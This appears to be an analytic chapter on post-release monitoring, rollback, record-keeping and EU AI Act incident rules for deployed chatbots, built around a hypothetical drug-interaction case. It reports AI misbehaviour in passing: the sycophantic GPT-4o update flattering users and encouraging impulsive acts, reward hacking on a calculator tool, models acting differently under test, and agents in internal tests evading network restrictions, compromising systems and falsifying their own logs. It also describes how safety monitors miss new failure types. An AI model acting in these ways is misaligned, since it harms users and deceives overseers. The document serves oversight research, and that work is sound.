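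Classifiers are also less reliable on types of failure that nobody has described to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of this on a monitor that watches coding agents inside OpenAI and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of attempts. To simulate new types of misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed the description of each type in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. Since reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 and 4, they could miss more than half of the serious cases of a new type. OpenAI was working on extra stages to show reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

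Wrong medical advice is even harder to catch because it usually breaks no content rule, so a person or another model has to check the facts. OpenAI tested an automated fact-checker for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the checker tended to find more real errors than the humans did. A developer that used such a checker on live conversations would still have many disputed claims to settle and would need to work out which errors could hurt someone.

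User ratings are easy to collect, but they record only what the user thought at the time. The woman might well have given the January answer a thumbs-up. Complaints are more informative, but they come only from people who have discovered a harm and connected it with the chatbot, which she did only after a doctor questioned her. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users reported factual errors. This helps with mistakes that users recognise, which are probably not the most dangerous ones. *Deployment Corrections* also suggests that developers follow the news and public incident databases, which may describe failures that nobody reported to them.

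Employees often use a model before the public does, and they can report worrying answers directly to the people who trained it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted internal use, with monitoring that pages staff who can stop a task. But employees are few and unrepresentative of the public, so a company full of programmers will probably find a coding fault long before it finds a bad answer about blood thinners.

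Another method is the *A/B test*, in which a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those from the old one. The test uses real users' questions, but rare failures may not appear often enough to measure. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of containing no examples, and could not reliably distinguish that rate from one twice as high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that the company's A/B measurements of bad responses in sensitive situations had wide error bars because such responses are rare.

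Outside researchers have no product to defend and may try things that employees did not think of. But OpenAI notes that outside researchers generally can't see how a model behaves in real use, because the conversations are private. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute. Predictions based on it were less accurate than those based on OpenAI's own data, but still useful.

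Privacy also limits what the developer itself can study. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who allowed the company to use their data for improving models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that came through the API, which would include conversations with a pharmacy's chatbot built on it.

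### Why tests before release miss rare failures

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the developer will most likely not see the fault in testing. If the released version then has 10 million conversations a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day.

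Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that they use a formula now known as the *rule of three*. After *n* cases without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*, if *n* is greater than 30.

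The rule follows from the calculation above. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls the approximation very accurate for large *n*.

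After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that would mean 3,000 failures daily. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault at least once.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule assumes the tests are independent and equally likely to fail. This is roughly true if testers pick questions at random from the conversations the model will really have. But suppose they write 100 questions and make 100 slight variations of each. If the model's success depends almost entirely on the underlying question rather than the wording, the tests are not independent. The 10,000 passes then provide little more evidence than 100, and the upper limit is nearer 3% than 0.03%. Reusing training material causes a related problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026)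 warned that two of the company's tests for malicious hidden instructions came from the same data as the model's training, so good results did not show that the model could resist new attacks.

Test questions may also differ from those users ask. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, let alone test them all. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as Williams and colleagues note. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct for this.

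Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each question by measuring how likely it is to produce a bad answer. Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one the next time. If question *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing the bad behaviour, the chance of at least one bad answer across *n* questions is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If a test question has a 10% chance of a dangerous answer, asking it once will miss the problem nine times out of ten, but asking it 100 times will almost certainly reveal it.

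Jones and colleagues then use the riskiest questions in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a large deployment. Each question gets a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*, the probability that the question gets a bad answer. For the highest scores, theory predicts a nearly straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Such a forecast could warn a developer of future failures, but an error that large could mean 1,000 failures a day instead of 100. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those asked in deployment.

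Williams and colleagues deal with that assumption by using real conversations. They take users' chats with the current version, remove identifying details, cut each chat off after a user's message, and have the new version write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

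The largest forecasting error involved a trick with a calculator tool, which the researchers classed as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage). They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the released model produced 35.2. They attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of recreating the live service's tools and software. Before checking the live data, they had also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of traffic. Even if that prediction held, a fault just below the limit could appear about 300 times in 10 million conversations. OpenAI has since added these simulations to its pre-release checks.

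### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind affected ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI released the faulty version after its tests had given good results.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

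The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of feedback, user memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI weights and combines several such signals in post-training. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

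Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the main signal counts for 60% and ratings for 40%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even if nobody intended it. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed.

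Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each candidate version, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. The testers had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but did not explicitly flag it this time, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The release process included no test designed to measure sycophancy.

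OpenAI launched the new version because its test results were encouraging, despite a few testers' misgivings, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and trials over the testers. The A/B test was an especially poor way to settle the disagreement, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and users tend to like being agreed with. The new reward signal had the same weakness, so the A/B test was unlikely to reveal the signal's effects.

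By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a *rollback*, putting the previous version back into service. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Users had the faulty version for up to five days, with some protection from the new prompt towards the end.

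The flattery was found and stopped quickly, whereas a wrong answer about blood thinners would probably have lasted much longer. The flattery appeared in every kind of conversation, and people could recognise it without expert knowledge. It also reached everyone over two days, so complaints came all at once and had an obvious cause.

Nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story sounded. Still, its second account includes unflattering facts, such as that it did not heed testers' doubts. Willison, who had called the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

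### What became of the promised reforms

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability. It would do so based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to improve its tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases it might add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model early.

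GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was the first major sign that OpenAI was following through. In training, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). The results from real use are more convincing, because OpenAI had trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. In an early A/B test, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In the section on sycophancy, OpenAI does not give a score at which it would have delayed the release.

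After that, sycophancy is hard to find in OpenAI's published results. The GPT-5.1 addendum of November 2025 and the safety evaluations in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026 give no figure for it. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) have no section on it, and neither does the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately or as part of a broader test. This is difficult to judge from outside because, as Willison complained, the GPT-5.1 addendum explained very little about what its benchmarks tested.

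OpenAI did add two related tests to its release process. In May 2025 it said that its research on emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) did not yet influence launches. In October it published new evaluations for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania, alongside an update prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. The next month, the OpenAI addendum described both evaluations as part of the standard safety review before a release.

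A developer may release a new version even if it does worse than the previous one on tests in the release process. On these difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable responses about emotional reliance rose from 68.8% in the August version of GPT-5 Instant to 98.6% in the October version, then fell to 94.5% in GPT-5.1 Instant. The share for mental health also fell, from 94.4% to 88.3%. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant anyway and said that it was investigating emotional reliance further. This may have been a reasonable decision, since the new version was still far better than August's, but users lost some of the recent improvement.

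The August 2026 release is closer to the GPT-4o case. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the version it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but went ahead with the release because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It promised to monitor the model and investigate why the results differed. As in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI gave more weight to user trials than to a warning from another source, although it had said in November that such trials give imprecise estimates of rare failures. This time, though, it published the warning, and the new model still scored higher than versions from earlier in the year.

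OpenAI's record on communication is also mixed. Its detailed card for the August update gave users much more information than GPT-4o users got in April 2025. But after accidentally shortening a GPT-5.2 model's thinking time on 10 January 2026, the company took 25 days to publish a note about the error. OpenAI has clearly learned from the GPT-4o failure, but the published evidence does not show that sycophancy alone would now stop a launch.

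### Prompt changes, filters, rollbacks and withdrawals

OpenAI had two ways to limit the damage in April 2025, and it used the faster one first. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt change** | Hours | Can alter unrelated answers; weaker than retraining | Services whose standing instructions the developer controls |
| **Filter** | Fast if a suitable classifier exists | Blocks some harmless answers; the model keeps its tendency | Only traffic that passes through the filter |
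| **Rollback** | About a day for GPT-4o | Restores old faults and removes improvements | Products that the developer switches back |
| **Withdrawal** | Potentially immediate | Users lose the service, and software that depends on it may stop working | Every copy the developer runs itself |

A prompt change is quick because the weights stay the same. OpenAI has moved some rules into the prompt for this reason. According to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, the company can rapidly update the rules on when a model must ask before taking a risky action. But prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does, as OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o case. Its more lasting remedy for sycophancy came with GPT-5, more than three months after the rollback.

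A filter leaves the model unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on tests of sexual content, and OpenAI added a separate safeguard to keep graphic material from reaching users. Adding a filter can be a sensible way to release a model that is better in other respects, but the fault will reappear wherever someone uses the model without the filter.

A rollback works only if an earlier version is available and does not have the same fault. It helped with GPT-4o because the update had introduced the problem. In the medication case, a rollback would have achieved nothing if the previous version gave the same dangerous answer. Withdrawing the model avoids this difficulty but takes away everything else it does, including giving correct answers to other patients. A developer might prefer to change the prompt so that the chatbot refers questions about blood thinners to a pharmacist,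 even though some people would then miss a useful warning.

None of these measures automatically reaches every product. When OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT in August 2026, its coding product Codex and its ChatGPT Work service kept using the July versions. A correction made only in the August weights would not have reached users of those two products.

They also do not help people who are already acting on a bad answer. If the developer had corrected the chatbot the day after the woman's conversation, she would still have been taking both drugs. To warn her, the developer would have needed to find her conversation, recognise the danger and send her a message. OpenAI's account of its response to the GPT-4o failure does not mention contacting anyone who might have acted on the model's encouragement.

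### Why nobody can recall open weights

All four measures depend on the developer running the model. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. These copies need no connection to the developer, so the company can't switch them off or see their conversations, and it may not know who has them. Whoever runs a copy also writes the system prompt and decides whether to keep any filters.

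The developer can still remove its own download page, ask other websites to remove their copies, and publish a warning or a corrected version. A licence might require users to stop using the model, but the developer would have to find them to enforce it. People may also be using modified copies under other names without knowing where the weights came from.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for outside researchers to find failures, because they can examine the weights directly and keep testing them for as long as they like. They may find a fault that the developer missed, and the developer may correct it within days. But a clinic that installed the faulty version in January would still be using it in June unless someone there had read the warning and replaced the files.

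## Which records let an old output be explained

When the woman complains in June, someone at the developer has to work out why the chatbot told her in January that the two drugs were safe together. A copy of the answer would help, but it wouldn't show what produced it. The weights, the instructions, her earlier messages and the surrounding software may all have contributed, and the evidence for each is probably stored in a different place.

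### What an investigator has to recover

| Record | How it could have affected the answer | Where it might be in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact weights** | They determine how likely each word fragment is | The developer's archive, if it keeps retired versions |
| **System prompt** | It may have told the model to keep answers short, or to refer drug questions to a pharmacist | The developer's history of prompt changes |
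| **Full context** | She may have named her blood thinner ten messages before she asked about the painkiller | The stored conversation |
| **User memory** | A saved note may have described her as healthy | Her account, though the notes may have changed since January |
| **Tool results** | A web search may have returned a page with bad advice | The logs; the page itself may have changed |
| **Filter versions** | A filter may have failed to catch the answer | The developer's release records |
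| **Routing** | A different version from the one she selected may have replied | The log of her request |
| **Sampling settings** | They control how often the service picks a less likely word | The log, or the history of settings |

Even the first item can be hard to identify, because one model name can cover several versions. In April 2025, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to one set of weights before the sycophantic update, another for a few days, and the earlier set again after the rollback. To avoid this confusion, software can request a *dated snapshot*, a version that the developer offers under a fixed name, usually one that includes a date. Software that requests the general name gets whichever snapshot the developer currently assigns to it. If a pharmacy had run the chatbot and logged only the general name, its log might not show which weights produced an answer.

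A dated model name still identifies only the weights. A developer or deployer could give each combination of weights, prompt, filters and settings a configuration number and store that number with every request. The investigator could then look up the January configuration instead of piecing it together from old emails and release notes.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Suppose the investigator recovers everything in the table and asks the woman's question again. The answer may still come out differently, mainly because the service chooses words partly at random. The model gives each possible next fragment a score, and the service turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

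*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the score of fragment *i* and *T* is a setting known as the *temperature*. If the only candidates are "safe" and "risky", and "safe" scores one point higher, the service picks "safe" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. An investigator who assumes the wrong temperature will misjudge how likely the January answer was.

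The service could also store the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices, and use it to repeat them. Even then, rounding can change the output. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large network performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two text fragments have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model selects, and that can change all the text after it.

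One rerun therefore proves little, so the investigator should do many. If 60 out of 200 reruns contain the dangerous advice, the version gave it about 30% of the time under those conditions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. If none do, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 1.5%, by the rule of three. In that case, either the January answer was a rare event or the reconstruction lacks something important.

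Reruns can also help explain the answer, because the investigator can change one thing at a time. If the dangerous advice appears in 30% of answers with the saved note about the woman's good health and in 2% without it, the note very probably contributed. This kind of explanation requires the old weights, but nobody has to understand the network's internal calculations.

### With the conversation and without it

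The woman cleared her chat history in February. If she had taken screenshots first, or a log had survived, the investigator could run her exact words through the archived January model and also test whether that version was likely to have written the reply. The investigator would feed the recorded reply to the model one fragment at a time and note the probability the model gives each fragment. The probability of the whole text is the product *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. This is tiny for any long answer, so the investigator would compare it between versions. Suppose the January weights give each of 200 fragments a probability 1.2 times as high, on average, as the April weights do. The reply is then 1.2²⁰⁰, or about 7 million billion, times as likely under the January weights. That would be very strong evidence about which of the two wrote it, if the rest of the context is right. Screenshots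 may leave out an earlier message that changed the answer.

Without a copy of the conversation, the investigator has only the user's five-month-old memory of it. The investigator can still write several versions of the question she remembers and run each many times on the January weights. This may show that the January version often gave dangerous advice about blood thinners, but it can't show whether she received such advice or had mentioned her dose. A request log without any text would help a little, by confirming that she used the chatbot that day and showing which configuration replied.

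If the developer has deleted the weights too, only indirect evidence remains, such as tests from before the release and complaints from other users.

### What preserved weights can prove

Anthropic's 2025 commitment to preserve its retired models would make these tests possible long after a version is retired. A 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems*, argued for retiring systems in ways that preserve them for history and research. A historian of AI can learn a great deal from the weights alone, but investigating the woman's complaint also requires the settings in use on the day the system gave the answer.

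Archived weights are evidence of how a version tends to behave, but they don't record when the developer learned about a fault, whether it tested for that fault, or who decided to release the model anyway. An outsider may also have to trust the results the developer reports, because the developer usually holds the only copy of the weights. The developer could make checking easier by publishing a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file, on the day of release. An auditor who got the same code from the archived file years later could be confident that nobody had altered the file since, but not that the live service had been running it.

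### How long EU law requires companies to keep records

The EU AI Act has rules on some of these records, but only for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for purposes such as hiring, education and credit assessment (Annex III), and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). The table follows *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act with this year's amendments.

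| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | Provider | Building the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| **18** | Provider | Keeping technical documentation, quality management documents and the declaration that the system complies with EU law | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| **19** | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
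| **26(6)** | Deployer | Keeping the automatic logs under its control | The same |

The six-month minimum gives way where other EU or national law provides otherwise, especially data protection law.

None of these duties has started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes, and some compliance guides still give it. Systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

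The rules would not have applied to the woman's conversation in January 2027. Even after 2028, an ordinary chatbot won't become high-risk just because someone asks it about medicine, since the classification depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. If a pharmacy gave a general chatbot a new medical purpose that made it high-risk, Article 25 would treat the pharmacy as the provider. The original developer would then have to supply technical documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

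A patient using a high-risk chatbot would be better off, but there are two large gaps. If a provider launched one on 1 September 2028, it would have to keep the technical documentation until September 2038, but it might delete the log of a conversation held on 10 September 2028 as early as March 2029. A patient who complained after a year could find that the documentation still existed but the record of the chatbot's answers to her did not. The six-month retention period for logs is only a minimum, and an authority could reasonably argue that logs of medical advice should be kept longer, because people may take many months to connect an illness with a conversation.

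The other gap is in what the logs must contain. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 12* calls for logging events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help providers and deployers monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not make clear whether a medical chatbot's log must contain the full question and answer. The documents that Article 18 covers do not include the model's weights.

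Authorities can demand the logs, but these articles give the patient no right to see them. She would have to rely on a court's power to order disclosure. If a provider goes bankrupt or stops trading, Article 18 requires each member state to decide how the documents will remain available to its authorities. By contrast, Anthropic's promise about weights doesn't guarantee anything after the company ceases to exist.

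The amendments also let the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order a company under its supervision to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The office can fine companies that disobey. It may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the act, so it could not simply give a patient evidence for her claim. However, the company would still have the logs if a court asked for them.

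### The order to keep deleted chats

The simplest way to make old answers explainable would be to keep every conversation indefinitely. A US court required something close to this on 13 May 2025, when it ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". *The New York Times* and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025) reports that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through the API, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

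In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order was unprecedented and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that it could no longer honour users' choices about what to delete, and that the court had no evidence to justify such a broad demand. OpenAI was defending its own interests as well as its users', but the loss of privacy was real. Someone who deleted a conversation about a divorce or an illness in June 2025 expected it to disappear.

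OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed to this, with exceptions. OpenAI would keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would also keep the outputs of certain accounts that the parties had chosen. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI complained that the newspaper still wanted it to keep a set of user data from April to September. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that in November the company was appealing against an order to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

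The order shows that a company can keep deleted conversations when a court requires it. It would have done little for the woman in the medication case, whose chat took place more than a year after the preservation duty ended. It also gave ordinary users no way to recover evidence for their own complaints, because its purpose was to preserve evidence for the publishers.

### Choosing what to keep

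The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have it erased. That right doesn't cover data needed for legal claims. If a company no longer needs a person's data but she needs it for a claim, she can also ask the company to restrict its use of the data, which in effect means locking it away. This could have helped the woman, but in February she didn't know she had a claim.

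Short retention periods are a problem even for companies investigating themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised some systems at OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If OpenAI had been deleting the relevant logs after 30 days, the earliest evidence might have been gone before anyone knew to look for it.

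A sensible compromise would be to keep different records for different lengths of time. A developer could delete the text of most conversations after a month or two but keep the configuration history for years, since prompts, filter versions and settings reveal little about any user. It could also keep conversations that a monitor has flagged or a user has complained about, and warn people who delete a chat about health that they may want to download a copy first. These measures would have preserved the woman's conversation only if a monitor had flagged it or she had downloaded a copy, but the investigator could have used the configuration history to find out exactly how the chatbot was running in January.

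Keeping old weights raises privacy problems, because a model can memorise details about people in its training data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on AI systems that process personal data, advises organisations to treat an archived model as carefully as the raw data unless they have checked it thoroughly. This means encrypting it, restricting access and planning for its "eventual deletion". Deletion is hard to reconcile with keeping weights for the life of a company. Developers can try to remove someone's information from a model through *machine unlearning*, but the edited weights would no longer be the version that gave the advice.

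The chapter also recommends checking for legal holds before deleting anything, and recording what the organisation deleted, when, and on whose authority. If that record showed that the January conversation was deleted in March on the normal schedule, the developer could use it in June to answer the suspicion that someone destroyed the conversation after receiving the complaint.

### Who decided, and who could have overruled them

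Even a perfect reconstruction of the answer would not show who approved the January version for release or who decided how thoroughly to test it on questions about medicines. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record such decisions before acting on them. Each record would name the people who supplied the evidence, challenged the decision and made it, and would state whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name, while an independent supervisor would read the full record. The names of those who had objected would stay with the supervisor, so that junior employees could speak up without being punished.

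A record like this for the GPT-4o update would have shown who weighed the testers' misgivings against the good test results, and why they went ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so a reasonable release would be defensible even if it turned out badly, but ignoring a warning without a written reason would not be. A company might pick one employee to take the blame for a collective failure, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the wider chain of evidence and objections in the record. They accept that a record achieves only answerability if it can't lead to consequences, and that the governance theories they draw on don't establish that the measures they propose will work.

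The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of these systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisational chart is inadequate evidence of this, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The guide recommends documenting the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they can turn to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

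These details are most likely to go missing with agents, because someone can set one up in an afternoon and leave it running for months. Suppose a pharmacy manager sets up an agent in January to answer customers' questions overnight, then leaves for another job in March. In April the developer replaces the model. The agent still follows the manager's instructions but doesn't have her reasons for them, so her colleagues may not know whether an odd rule is a mistake or a precaution.

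Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. They cite a 2026 survey, commissioned by a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running but only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down old ones. They advise treating these figures as rough. The pharmacy could also require a renewal whenever the model version changes, because the manager approved only the old version's behaviour.

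The register records who is responsible for an agent, but the pharmacy also needs a reliable log of what the agent did. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that a separate monitoring system write this log, because some of the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own logs. The OpenClaw agent's editable character file posed a milder version of the same problem. A saved copy of each earlier version, with the date and author of every change, would have shown where the file's lines came from even if the operator had never come forward.

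## How failures are reported outside the company

Suppose the developer's investigation in June confirms that the January version often told people on blood thinners that anti-inflammatories were safe. Regulators and rival developers would benefit from knowing, because other companies' models may make the same mistake. Whether the developer has to tell anyone depends on where the woman lives, how serious her injury was and how the law classifies the chatbot.

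### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. Spain's AI regulator interprets this to mean that providers need performance indicators, logs, automatic alerts and regular tests of speed and accuracy, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. Under the European Union's July amendments, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its own guidance, including a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

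Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents*, a term that covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition leaves out near misses. If a pharmacist had stopped the woman from taking the second drug, nobody would have had to report the chatbot's answer, although the fault would have been the same.

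*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is usually due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first. The provider reports to the *market surveillance authority* (the national regulator that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident happened. This authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

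The July amendments changed who first receives reports about many chatbots. If the same company develops both the model and the system built on it, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Article 73 does not require anyone to send the report, or a warning based on it, to other developers.

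One rule could help preserve evidence about old versions. A provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A developer that overwrote its only copy of the faulty weights while looking for the error could break this rule. But the rule would probably not have prevented the routine replacement in April, two months before anyone complained, and it sets no minimum period for keeping the old weights.

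Article 73 doesn't specify whether a report must name the model version. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's reporting template has fields for a product's ID in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. These fields work well for a labelled device, but a chatbot provider might enter the app's version number, which wouldn't identify the model's weights.

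The article also does not mention retired versions. It applies to systems "placed on the Union market", and the deadline depends on when someone becomes aware of the incident, so the natural reading is that a provider must still report an incident it discovers after retiring a version. It is less clear how long monitoring must continue, because a version's "lifetime" could end when the provider withdraws it or when the last customer stops using it.

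The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is also debatable. The July amendments postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, but did not change when these two articles start to apply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. However, the amendments also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and exempted older systems whose design stays largely unchanged. Article 73 may therefore cover few systems before December 2027.

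If a chatbot qualified as a medical device, Article 73 would require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU law on medical devices has its own system for reporting injuries. The woman's bleeding would be reported through that system, whose staff are used to investigating harm to patients but may know little about model versions.

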